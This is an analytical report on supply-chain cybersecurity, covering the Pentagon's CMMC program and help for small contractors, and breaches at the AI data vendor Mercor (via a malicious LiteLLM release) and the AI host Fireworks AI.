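Katie Arrington started CMMC as a Pentagon official in 2019. In 2025, as the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, she told companies to stop "complaining" about the program, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Stop doing that’* (2025). By August 2026 she had left office, and she defended the program in a Defense One opinion article, *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026).

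She argues that companies could promise to follow basic security practices without anyone verifying the promise, and that adversaries noticed. She thinks states and ransomware gangs are faster, better funded and more aggressive than they were five years ago, which makes this a bad time to loosen the standard. She opposes any change to the contract requirements behind CMMC.

Davies didn't change those requirements, so much of Arrington's defense of the standard doesn't address the decision she was writing about. They disagree about whether someone other than the contractor should check compliance. The audits support Arrington, because nearly every check of contractors' security has found firms that fell short of what they had agreed to do. She has an obvious interest in the program's reputation, but others reached the same findings before and after she built it.

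Her article is weaker on practical matters. She doesn't mention the shortage of assessors. Neither she nor Davies offers evidence on whether certified firms lose less data than others, so the benefit of the outside assessment is uncertain even if the assessors find real faults.

Arrington concedes that the Pentagon sometimes applies the program to the wrong firms. Officials and contractors decide manually what counts as CUI, often without a full view of how data moves down the supply chain. She writes that two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can get very different assessments. Some small businesses pay for extensive assessments to protect data that isn't CUI, while others hold sensitive data under light requirements. She would use AI to sort contract language and flag mismatches between what a prime's contract designates and what its subcontractors receive. A contracting official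 would make the final decision.

Requiring Level 2 certification only for subcontractors that receive CUI would help with both problems. If the component maker's packing-crate supplier never receives CUI, it shouldn't need Level 2, and assessors would have one fewer firm to visit. This wouldn't be enough by itself, because the Pentagon would have to cut the number of firms needing certificates by about two thirds before the 633 assessors could keep up.

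The existing assessors could also check firms at random. Under the earlier assumptions, they could visit about a tenth of 100,000 firms each year. If a visit always exposed a false score, the annual chance of discovery would rise from the hypothetical 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10, and the expected penalty would rise from $10,000 to about $50,000. Even firms not yet visited would have more reason to keep their promises. The Pentagon can still check selected firms, but the effect depends on how often it does.

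### What companies told the Pentagon

The Pentagon asked for comments on the program by 14 August. Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half favored the pause and some reform.

According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the Pentagon asked companies for their five "most prohibitive" cost drivers or other burdens in complying with CMMC and NIST SP 800-171 together, and for changes that would "drastically" reduce costs without weakening protection. It also asked which controls reduced risk the most. None of its seven questions asked directly whether outside assessments should continue, and a company citing the cost of "compliance" could mean the assessment or the controls.

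In late October, Federal News Network reported on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which recounts the reporting, 509 of these came from the defense industrial base. The accounts don't explain why this total is lower than Davies's. If the 997 are typical of all the responses, nearly half came from outside the industrial base, so the finding that "more than half" favored a pause doesn't establish that most contractors did. The responses also aren't a random sample, because companies with strong views are more likely to write.

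Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of outside assessments, but as one expense among several. Federal News Network went a little too far with its headline that the Pentagon's reasons for the pause were "falling apart". The responses do weaken the claim that the outside assessment was the main expense, and that suspending it would therefore relieve small firms of most of their costs. But they don't contradict Davies on the shortage of assessors, which doesn't depend on what companies find expensive. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, so it has a reason to stress the duties that remain.

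Redspin backed the pause even though it sells the assessments. In *Reforming CMMC RFI*, it agreed with the Pentagon that the certification model doesn't scale to the more than 100,000 companies that need it. Other assessors asked Davies how the Pentagon would prove that companies follow the rules, and she acknowledged that her department still had to solve that. Cummings (2026) reports in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that universities wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts.

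Like Arrington, companies and officials also complained that CUI was marked inconsistently. Respondents wanted program offices to mark CUI consistently, including which parts of a document are CUI. They also wanted standard guidance on common types of data. If the prime could see that only two pages of a 60-page package were CUI, it could send those two to the machine shop and none to the crate maker. That would reduce both the number of copies and the cost without requiring outside assessors.

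Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described the task force's short- and medium-term options. In the short term, these include better marking, more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer rules on which systems need protection. In the medium term, the program could give companies credit for work done under other security frameworks, allow different deadlines for fixing gaps, and move to Revision 3 of the NIST list. The task force also discussed restarting a narrower Phase II. The task force's 60 days ended in September, and by early December the Pentagon had announced neither a restart nor a cancellation.

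Despite the pause, most respondents to a Redspin survey were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it, and security spending had largely stayed the same, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin is an assessor, so the companies that answered its survey are probably keener on certification than most, and are unlikely to include small shops that never planned to apply.

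## Security services and shared systems supplied to small contractors

Contract clauses and certificates leave a small firm to secure itself, but the government, a prime or a commercial provider can do part of the work. For a twenty-person shop, this help could matter more than the suspension of outside assessments, because most of the cost of compliance comes from implementing the controls. The NSA offers free services that protect a firm's existing network, and an Army pilot gives small firms a separate place to keep CUI.

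### The NSA's filter and its scans

The NSA runs its services for contractors through a center it set up in 2020. To enroll, a firm confirms its eligibility and signs an agreement, according to the NSA's *DIB Services* (2024). The NSA invites companies with active Pentagon contracts but doesn't say whether subcontracts count. One enrolled firm is the small component maker whose owner feared a back door, and such companies often sell to other contractors.

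Setting up the web-address filter took that firm 15 minutes. When someone at a machine shop clicks a link, the computer first uses the site's name to look up its numeric address. An enrolled shop sends the lookup to a filtering service, which checks the name against commercial lists of malicious sites and a list from the NSA. If the name is on a list, the service blocks the lookup and the computer can't connect. The filter can also stop malicious software already on the computer from contacting its controller by name.

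Unlike members of DC3's program, a shop that uses the filter doesn't have to load and check threat indicators, and the NSA doesn't have to send out its list. In return, the NSA receives lookup data that helps it study how foreign states target contractors.

By May 2024 the service was handling 70 million lookups a day and had blocked billions of malicious ones. But the number of blocked lookups is a poor measure of thefts prevented. An infected computer that retries a blocked name every ten seconds makes more than 3 million attempts a year, so about 320 such computers would produce a billion blocked lookups a year.

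The NSA also scans firms from the outside. It lists the systems a firm exposes to the internet, checks them for known flaws and ranks the flaws, giving priority to those that attackers are already exploiting. The ranking helps a firm that has one IT employee and no time to fix everything. Such a scan could well have found the year-old flaw in the Australian firm's helpdesk server, although someone would still have had to install the update.

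More than 1,000 companies had signed up for the center's services by May 2024. That is about 1% of the defense industrial base by the NSA's minimum estimate of 100,000 companies, or 0.5% by GAO's figure of 200,000. Enrollment may have grown since. The count also understates the center's reach, because its partners include major service providers, which can use what they learn from the NSA to protect customers that never enrolled.

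### What the filter and scans can't see

The filter and the scans cover only the boundary between a firm and the internet. Neither detects a thief who logs in to the shop's email from another country with a stolen password, because the shop's computers make no lookup for the filter to check and the login page has no flaw for a scan to find. Neither detects an intruder copying the actuator drawing from one computer in the shop to another. The filter also misses software that contacts a numeric address directly, and malicious sites that nobody has listed yet. In the Australian case, neither service would have revealed that the firm used one administrator password on every machine.

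The NSA has a separate service for weaknesses of that kind. Automated software from the security company Horizon3 attacks a firm's internal network as an intruder would and reports what it could reach. Defense One reported that about 200 firms had used the service by August 2025. The tests found more than 50,000 vulnerabilities, or about 250 per firm, and the firms soon dealt with more than 70% of them. That could still leave around 75 open at the average firm, and an intruder may need only one. The tests also don't detect later intrusions.

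One of these tests found the store of 3 million files about aircraft carriers and submarines. Fixing the flaw the test exploited would still leave the files there for the next intruder. A contractor can use an enclave to keep the files somewhere else.

### The Army's pilot

In October 2024 Gabe Camarillo, then under secretary of the Army, announced a pilot called Next-Gen Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves, or NCODE. The Army estimated that about half of the 12,000 small firms it worked with faced medium or high cyber risk. According to Breaking Defense's *Army to defend small businesses against hackers with NCODE secure cloud enclave* (2024), Camarillo described "a network enclave that we lend to them", which Army security experts would run. The enclave would be separate from the Army's own networks, so firms could use their usual software without the slow approval that Pentagon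 computers require. The Army planned to spend $26 million on the pilot over two years.

In the pilot that began in May 2026, the Army vets and pays commercial providers but no longer plans to defend the enclave itself. Washington Technology's *Army's NCODE pilot takes shape with eight-company cyber pool* (2026) reported that the Army chose eight companies from 31 bids to compete for work under a $49 million contract that runs until May 2031. The U.S. Army's *NEXT-GEN COMMERCIAL OPERATIONS in DEFENDED ENCLAVES (NCODE) for SMALL BUSINESS* now describes a marketplace where small firms deal with these providers "without extraneous government intervention".

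Summit 7 (2026), one of the eight, wrote that the pilot could serve up to 1,000 firms and was open to contractors of every military service. It described NCODE as being for businesses with 2 to 10 employees, which, taken literally, would exclude a machine shop with 20. Summit 7 expected a main program for thousands of firms to follow within six months. That period ended in November, and it is unclear whether the main program has started. Another provider's undated paper, Exostar's *A Standardized Pathway to Cybersecurity Compliance for the Defense Industrial Base*, lists only two active providers, Exostar and ATX Defense. Both were approaching small suppliers to Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defense system, and offering enclaves at no initial cost.

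### The actuator drawing in an enclave

Suppose the component maker wants the machine shop to quote for the actuator housing, and the shop has an enclave that works as a remote desktop, which is one common design:

1. The component maker puts the drawing in the enclave instead of attaching it to an ordinary email.
2. The shop's estimator logs in with a password and a second proof of identity.
3. The estimator opens the drawing in a program that runs on the provider's server. The shop's computer receives only a picture of the screen.
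4. The estimator works out a price and replies from the enclave's email.

An intruder who searches the shop's office network finds no drawings to copy. If the intruder controls the estimator's computer, they can still capture drawings from the screen, but that is slower than copying a whole folder.

The arrangement becomes less secure once the shop wins the job and the machinist has to turn the drawing into a cutting program. The NCODE providers so far supply office tools such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, though Exostar expects manufacturing environments to come later. Even if the machinist could write the program inside the enclave, it would still have to reach the milling machine, over the shop's network or on a USB stick. The program describes the cutter's path, from which a skilled engineer could work out much of the housing's shape. The inspector and the plating company may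 also need copies of the drawing, and the enclave's provider can't protect the program or the drawing once they have been exported.

An enclave therefore suits an engineering consultancy better than a machine shop. A machine shop could still reduce what a thief finds on site by keeping its archive in the enclave and only the current job's files on the shop floor. The Australian theft was large because the firm had files from many projects in one place.

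The shop also remains responsible for some security duties. Camarillo said that working in the enclave would meet all of the Pentagon's requirements, but the U.S. Army's *Army to pilot secure, cloud environment for small businesses* (2024) promised only "a majority" of the CMMC controls. The more modest claim is easier to believe, since a cloud provider can't lock the shop's doors or check its visitors. Exostar uses a written table to divide the duties between provider and firm. An owner who thinks the enclave covers everything could leave the rest undone and unknowingly submit a false score.

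### What it costs, and help from Congress

If NCODE spent all $49 million on 1,000 firms over five years, that would come to $9,800 per firm per year. Commercial prices are in the same range. PreVeil, which sells encrypted file storage and email, told the Pentagon's CMMC review that its small and medium customers pay an average of $8,300 a year for the systems that protect CUI. Software for the compliance paperwork costs another $3,500. Together, the two would cost the shop with $2 million in defense work 0.6% of its sales, far below the SBA's estimates for full compliance. PreVeil was promoting its own product, and its price doesn't include securing the shop floor.

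PreVeil advises firms to give enclave access only to staff who handle CUI. This lowers the bill, since providers usually charge by the user, but a shop can restrict access too much. If only the owner and the estimator have accounts, they will print the drawings or email them to the machinists.

Storage at PreVeil's price for all of the roughly 87,000 small firms that the Pentagon expects to handle CUI would cost about $720 million a year. A much smaller proposal, for the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, would create a $50 million grant program to help small businesses and newcomers with their costs, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. The money would pay for 420 to 480 outside assessments at the Pentagon's estimated cost, or a year of PreVeil's storage for about 6,000 firms. The House and Senate drafts of the previous year's act also included help for small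 contractors, according to Defense and Munitions' *Help may be coming for businesses needing CMMC* (2025). Both reports describe proposals, so they aren't evidence that any firm has received money.

The Pentagon's Mentor-Protégé Program pairs small firms with larger, established contractors. GAO considered it a good source of advice on certification, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO Evaluation of CMMC Program and Important Information for Defense Contractors*.

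A prime could go further and host its suppliers' work on its own systems. It already has the drawing, so hosting wouldn't give another company a copy, and it could close a supplier's access when the job ended. But a shop with ten customers might have to work in ten systems. The component maker would also have to tell the prime which machine shop it uses, and it may not want to. Each account would give attackers another possible way into the prime, much like the remote-access services the Iran-linked group used to reach its targets.

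### The IT companies that small firms already rely on

Many small firms already leave their security to a managed service provider, an outside company that runs its clients' computers, networks and cloud accounts. The provider's staff can often reset passwords and install software at every client. Amy Edwards, who handles legislative affairs for a group representing such providers, and the lawyer Michael McLaughlin argue in *The Pentagon’s cyber rules leave MSPs as an attack vector* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) that the Pentagon has overlooked this access. In 2021 attackers targeted providers through Kaseya's remote-management product and encrypted the systems of hundreds of the providers' clients.

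Edwards and McLaughlin point out that only about 40 providers have a Level 2 certificate, although tens of thousands serve American businesses. This comparison overstates the gap, because many of those providers probably have no defense clients. More worryingly, they note that the Pentagon has no record of which contractors use which providers, so it can't tell whether the 30 shops that hold a drawing share a single administrator.

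They want Congress to require any provider with administrative access to CUI systems to hold a certificate at its client's level. Providers that already have one would benefit commercially from such a law, but it would also save scarce assessors time. Examining one provider that runs the networks of 50 machine shops would check many of the controls at all 50. PreVeil makes a similar proposal for cloud platforms, which assessors now examine again for each customer. Someone would still have to check the controls that each shop handles itself.

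### One richer target

A shared enclave that pools many firms' data is a more valuable target than any one shop, so attackers would have good reason to spend far more effort on it. A single break-in could expose every customer's files, including documents that are revealing only when combined.

Small contractors that share a system can split the cost of professional security. At the Pentagon's figure of $108.92 an hour for a security analyst, keeping one on duty around the clock costs about $954,000 a year. That is nearly half the defense sales of the $2 million shop, but $954 per firm if 1,000 firms share the cost.

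Whether pooling protects a particular drawing also depends on how many firms hold it. Suppose, as before, that a shop with its own files has a 3% chance of losing the drawing in a year. In an enclave, the shop's own risk from stolen logins and exported copies is only 1%, but all the shops share the risk of a break-in at the enclave. The table compares an enclave that has a 2% chance of a break-in with one that attracts enough attention to raise that chance to 20%. The numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that breaches are independent.

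| Shops holding the drawing | Separate systems | Enclave with 2% risk | Enclave with 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 24% |
| 30 | 60% | 28% | 41% |

*Chance that a thief gets the drawing in a year*

The enclave lowers the risk to a drawing held by 30 shops even if it is badly defended, but it doesn't help when only one shop holds the drawing, even if it is well defended. The table follows only one drawing, so it doesn't show the risk of losing many customers' files together. At a 2% annual risk, the enclave has about an 18% chance over ten years of a break-in that could expose every customer's files at once. If 30 separate shops held the files and their risks were independent, it is very unlikely that all of them would be broken into.

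Having eight NCODE providers should limit the damage from a break-in at any one of them, but the providers may not be fully independent. Summit 7 builds on Microsoft's government cloud, and Exostar's paper gives Microsoft 365 as an example of the tools offered, so a flaw in Microsoft's systems could affect several providers. Small firms that use the same commercial email service or managed service provider already share this kind of risk, often without the professional monitoring that is supposed to justify the risk.

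PreVeil answers the objection with end-to-end encryption. The sender's computer encrypts the drawing and only the recipient's computer can decrypt it, so a thief who breaks into the provider's servers gets files that can't be read. This makes the shared store much less valuable to attack. But the provider also supplies the software that decrypts the files, and an attacker who tampered with an update could read them on customers' machines. In 2020, attackers used tampered updates against customers of SolarWinds, a software company.

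This kind of encryption also leaves the shop responsible for some of the security, because its computer holds a readable copy of a drawing whenever someone opens it. A server that can't read a drawing can't run design or cutting software on it, so if NCODE adds cloud-based manufacturing tools, their providers will need the drawings in readable form.

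## The 2026 breach at Mercor, a data vendor to AI developers

AI developers also give sensitive material to outside companies whose staff have to read it. Some are data vendors, which supply training data, expert workers and human ratings of model answers. In March 2026 an intruder downloaded data from one vendor, Mercor, a three-year-old San Francisco company whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is still unclear how much the theft revealed about how these customers train their models.

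### What a data vendor does

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further on material that people make for training, and Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and other specialists to make this material. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter calls such expert data one large reason models kept improving after developers had used most of the web.

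*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the work through a writer it calls Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed detailed criteria for judging other answers. A single task took hours. Managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for.

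The criteria matter because a computer can test whether a program runs but can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way. For example, a lawyer might write a task about a lease. An answer gets five points for stating that the tenant's right to leave early has expired and three for giving the correct date, and loses four for citing a court case that doesn't exist. The developer's model writes 16 answers, a second model scores them against the criteria, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers like the best ones. The developer can repeat this without paying the lawyer again, and so can anyone who steals the task and the criteria.

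Data vendors hold tasks and, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), now also build practice environments in which a model carries out a job and software checks the result. Mercor also has files on its workers, including identity documents and recorded interviews. 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reported that by August, five months after the breach, Mercor was looking to buy code, chat messages, emails and recorded meetings from failed or acquired startups. Such records contain information about people who have never dealt with Mercor.

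None of this includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so a thief who copied everything a data vendor had still couldn't run its customers' models. But the thief could learn what a developer is trying to improve and what it considers a good answer. For example, two thousand lease tasks would suggest that the developer wants law firms as customers, and the criteria would show which mistakes its model still makes.

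The picture would be incomplete, because a vendor may not know how a developer combines the tasks with other data or which tasks helped. It would also go out of date as new models stopped making the old mistakes.

### Forty minutes of bad software

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack back to another tool:

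1. A group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it got the login details of someone who maintains LiteLLM.
2. It used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public store from which programmers download code in the Python language.
3. Computers that installed either version ran hidden software that collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud accounts, and sent them to the attackers.

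The malware then let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which Massachusetts published. The Next Web dates the malicious versions to 27 March, which would be three days after the intruder got in. A date of 24 March is more likely, since VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* reports that LiteLLM disclosed the problem that day.

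The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but programmers download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the attack affected more than 2,500 organizations. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that Mercor was the first to confirm publicly that it was a victim.

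Removing the bad versions quickly protected companies that hadn't installed them yet, but it didn't cancel the stolen keys, which work until their owner replaces them. A company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided the bad ones. Mercor says it detected the intruder quickly, although the dates it gives allow for almost a week of access. It has since added round-the-clock monitoring, which suggests it had less monitoring in March.

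### What the thieves took

On 30 March the extortion gang Lapsus$ announced that it had Mercor's data. It isn't clear how the gang got the data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that researchers at the security company Wiz thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. The table compares Mercor's account, from the notice and a June statement by Mercor (2026), with claims by the gang and by people suing the company.

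| | What Mercor confirmed | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | An intruder downloaded data | About 4 terabytes |
| Workers | Sensitive data on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, affecting more than 40,000 people |
| Customers | A "very limited" impact | Exposure of customers' datasets and secret projects |
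| Mercor's software | No confirmation | 939 gigabytes of source code |

The two accounts of the workers' data are compatible, because 40,000 people are less than 1% of five million. Lapsus$ also published samples, which appeared to include messages from the workplace chat service Slack and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had real data, but they don't confirm how much. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported an earlier claim of only hundreds of gigabytes.

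Even an accurate total would be a poor guide to how many training secrets leaked, because the stolen data could contain most of a developer's work with Mercor or none of it. About three quarters of the 4 terabytes is supposed to be videos and identity documents, and text takes up very little space. If a task with its answer and criteria takes 20 kilobytes, 100,000 tasks would fit into 2 gigabytes.

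Mercor said the effect on customers was limited because many of them have its workers use the customers' own platforms. That makes sense, because a thief can't copy files from Mercor's computers if they stay on OpenAI's, much as an enclave keeps drawings off a machine shop's network. But Mercor didn't say that all customers do this, and workers may discuss their instructions in chat channels. Mercor gave each customer its own findings, so the customers may know much more than the public does.

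There is no public evidence that a state took part. Kannegieter describes the hackers as an independent crime group. He adds that more sophisticated attackers may also have tried to get the data, but labels this speculation. A foreign state or rival developer wouldn't have needed to break in, because the group was offering the data for sale.

The reported price for the data was $1 million, and the buyer wouldn't get exclusive use. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so Kannegieter argues that the data could be a bargain if it covers a substantial share of their projects. He acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether it does. He expects Chinese developers to try to get such data, but it is not known whether anyone bought the Mercor data.

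### Meta left and the others stayed

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later said it had ended the relationship as part of a security review. OpenAI investigated but didn't stop its projects with Mercor. As of early April, Anthropic hadn't commented publicly on what it might have lost.

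Mercor wrote in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

The breach did little visible harm to Mercor's business. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its annualized June revenue was $2 billion. Weinberg and Hornstein reported on its finances in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and 茄子 (2026) gave the figures in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor also gave the $2 billion figure publicly, according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. By July it was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and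 buys Deeptune*.

The remaining customers may have seen Mercor's private findings and concluded that little had leaked, or they may have needed the data too much to leave. If they stayed because they needed the data, the fear of losing customers gives a vendor only a weak reason to spend more on security.

Mercor first emailed the affected workers in early April but didn't tell individuals what the thieves had taken from them until late June, when it offered two years of free credit monitoring. In several lawsuits filed after the breach, plaintiffs accuse Mercor of losing personal data, and also of monitoring its contractors and using interview recordings to train AI without properly telling them. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it follows the law.

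### Five customers behind one lock

About 91% of Mercor's first-half revenue, or roughly $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the newer companies Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, all of which compete with one another.

A vendor can be worth attacking if it serves several rival companies, even if it wouldn't be with only one customer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt to break in costs the attacker $300,000, succeeds one time in ten, and yields material worth $1 million per customer if it succeeds. With one customer, the expected return is $100,000, which is less than the attack costs. With five, it is $500,000, so the attack is profitable on average even though the vendor's defenses are the same.

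The thief can also compare what the customers asked for, which no customer can do itself. A kind of task that all five buy probably works, and one that only a single customer buys may be part of that customer's advantage. Each customer is also likely to judge the vendor's security by what it alone could lose, although the attacker is after the data of all of them. Kannegieter wants the government to give important data vendors threat intelligence and security testing, as the NSA does for defense contractors.

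A data vendor's investors and staff can also pose risks. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau), citing Reuters, says that Google planned to stop using the vendor Scale AI after Meta invested in it in 2025, because Meta's rivals feared that their plans would leak. Forbes reported that Mercor fired the lead manager of its Anthropic account for embezzlement. Former employees said the manager had recruited family members, a father and brother, as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The accusation concerned money, not data, but someone in that job would presumably know a good deal about Anthropic's projects.

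### Selling to Chinese developers

Mercor and some of its American competitors also sell to AI developers in China. In August, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The estimate is fairly weak. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the estimate covers data labeling in general, with no separate figure for practice environments.

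Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, objected that some of the US vendors supplying data to Chinese AI companies also work for the Pentagon. He said companies that help Chinese firms with military ties build better AI shouldn't get US government contracts (King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). Mercor was planning to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

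The argument became public in early December, when the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor, criticized it for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor also faced accusations that it was helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, confirmed that it had Chinese customers but denied helping anyone copy a model. He said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which relays Forbes's reporting.

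Forbes's earlier report put the share at about 2% for the second quarter. Both figures could be right for different periods. At June's revenue, the two shares would come to $20 million and $40 million a year, or 4% and 8% of the estimated $500 million. Mercor would then be a fairly small part of the trade. But even a small sale could pass on a useful method, so a low share of revenue doesn't settle the accusation.

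Suppose a Chinese developer wants lease tasks like those in the earlier example. Mercor can pay a lawyer to write new ones and sell them to the developer, which is ordinary business and, as far as is publicly known, legal. If Mercor instead delivered the tasks written for OpenAI, it would presumably breach its contract with OpenAI. If Lapsus$ sold the developer those same tasks, it would be selling stolen data. There is no public evidence that Mercor passed one customer's tasks to another, or that Lapsus$ sold any to a Chinese developer.

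A lawyer who has written 200 tasks for OpenAI has learned what OpenAI considers a good task, and so has the project's manager. The next customer's tasks may look similar even if nobody copies a file. An outsider who compared the two sets couldn't easily tell whether the similarity came from experience or copying, so both the accusation that old tasks were passed on and the denial are hard to check.

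A developer can also copy a rival without any data vendor. In July a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). One way to copy a model is distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. China also has its own data vendors. One of them, UniPat, was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old. If American vendors stopped selling to China, its developers would still have other sources of expert data.

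### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

Katya's second Mercor project was to rate a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and practicing their English. Contract work like this exposes an AI product's users as well as its developer.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology outlet 404 Media, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read what people write to ChatGPT, sometimes whole conversations. A contractor opens a real user's prompt, summarizes what the person wants, and rates and criticizes several possible answers. The aims include making ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers.

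The contractors don't see usernames, and an OpenAI model tries to remove personal information before they start. But some tasks come with a summary of what the user has asked before, which may include where the person lives. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Suppose that 500 reviewers each read 40 conversations a day for 250 days, that one conversation in ten contains something identifying, and that the filter misses 2% of those. The reviewers would read 5 million conversations a year, and 10,000 of them would still identify someone. (These numbers are invented.)

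Project Lily became public through leaked documents, not through the Mercor breach. Cox saw instruction guides, chat channels, the rating system and several users' real prompts. In some of the prompts, users asked ChatGPT to keep what they said private. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got any ChatGPT conversations. Keeping the work on the developer's own platform would make stealing conversations harder, but it would do less to stop a reviewer from photographing the screen or describing a conversation to someone else.

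## Breaches at AI hosting, analytics and testing suppliers

Some of Mercor's customers limited the data Mercor held by keeping work on their own platforms. A company that pays an outside host to run an AI model has less choice, because the host's computers must read each request to answer it. Hosts may also store customers' training data and the keys to their other systems. In October 2026 criminals broke into one such host, Fireworks AI, and at least three of its customers (Uber, Cursor and Notion) had data exposed.

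### Two intrusions in one month

Fireworks runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a summary of the company's two bulletins, reports that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to measure a model's performance. Some customers had stored access keys in those settings. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or prompts.

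The other intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the attacker used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run unauthorized software, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The cloud provider was two contracts away from Fireworks' customers, who may never have heard of it.

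On 9 November Fireworks reported much worse damage than before. The attacker had accessed invoices and other account information and, for a limited number of customers, keys, datasets and "incomplete" model weights. Fireworks still had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its main service, which doesn't store them by default. It hasn't explained how the attacker got the internal credentials.

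"Incomplete" could mean part of a file, which may be useless, or a model still in training, which can often run. If the weights came from open models, the valuable part is what the customer's own training added. The largest developers keep the weights of their closed models mostly with large cloud companies, so this theft is weak evidence of how safe those weights are.

Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models, a practice called LLMjacking. The thief uses a stolen key to run models and resells the access cheaply, and the key's owner gets the bill. 杨 cites a warning from Google and Mandiant that some companies had run up more than $100,000 in abnormal charges in a day. A host can therefore be worth attacking for its computing power alone, and customers' data may have been a secondary target.

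### What the attacker reached at Uber, Cursor and Notion

| Customer | Way in | Data exposed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The supplier's valid login to a cloud store that Uber had built for it | Driver's license records and personal details | More than 149,000 people |
| Cursor | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Records of coding sessions, then some source code, support emails and credentials | Session records of fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode |
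| Notion | Data that Fireworks held | Transcripts of AI chats | Under 1% of workspaces |

Uber told California that someone had used compromised credentials at a service provider to get the company's data, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) identifies the provider as Fireworks.

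The attacker used the login on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. Uber heard from the provider on 9 October and cut the connection. If Fireworks had warned all its customers on 6 October, Uber might have canceled the login before anyone abused it. Fireworks may not have known yet which customers were at risk, and a general warning would have made thousands of them replace keys unnecessarily, but replacing a key is usually much less work than notifying 149,000 people.

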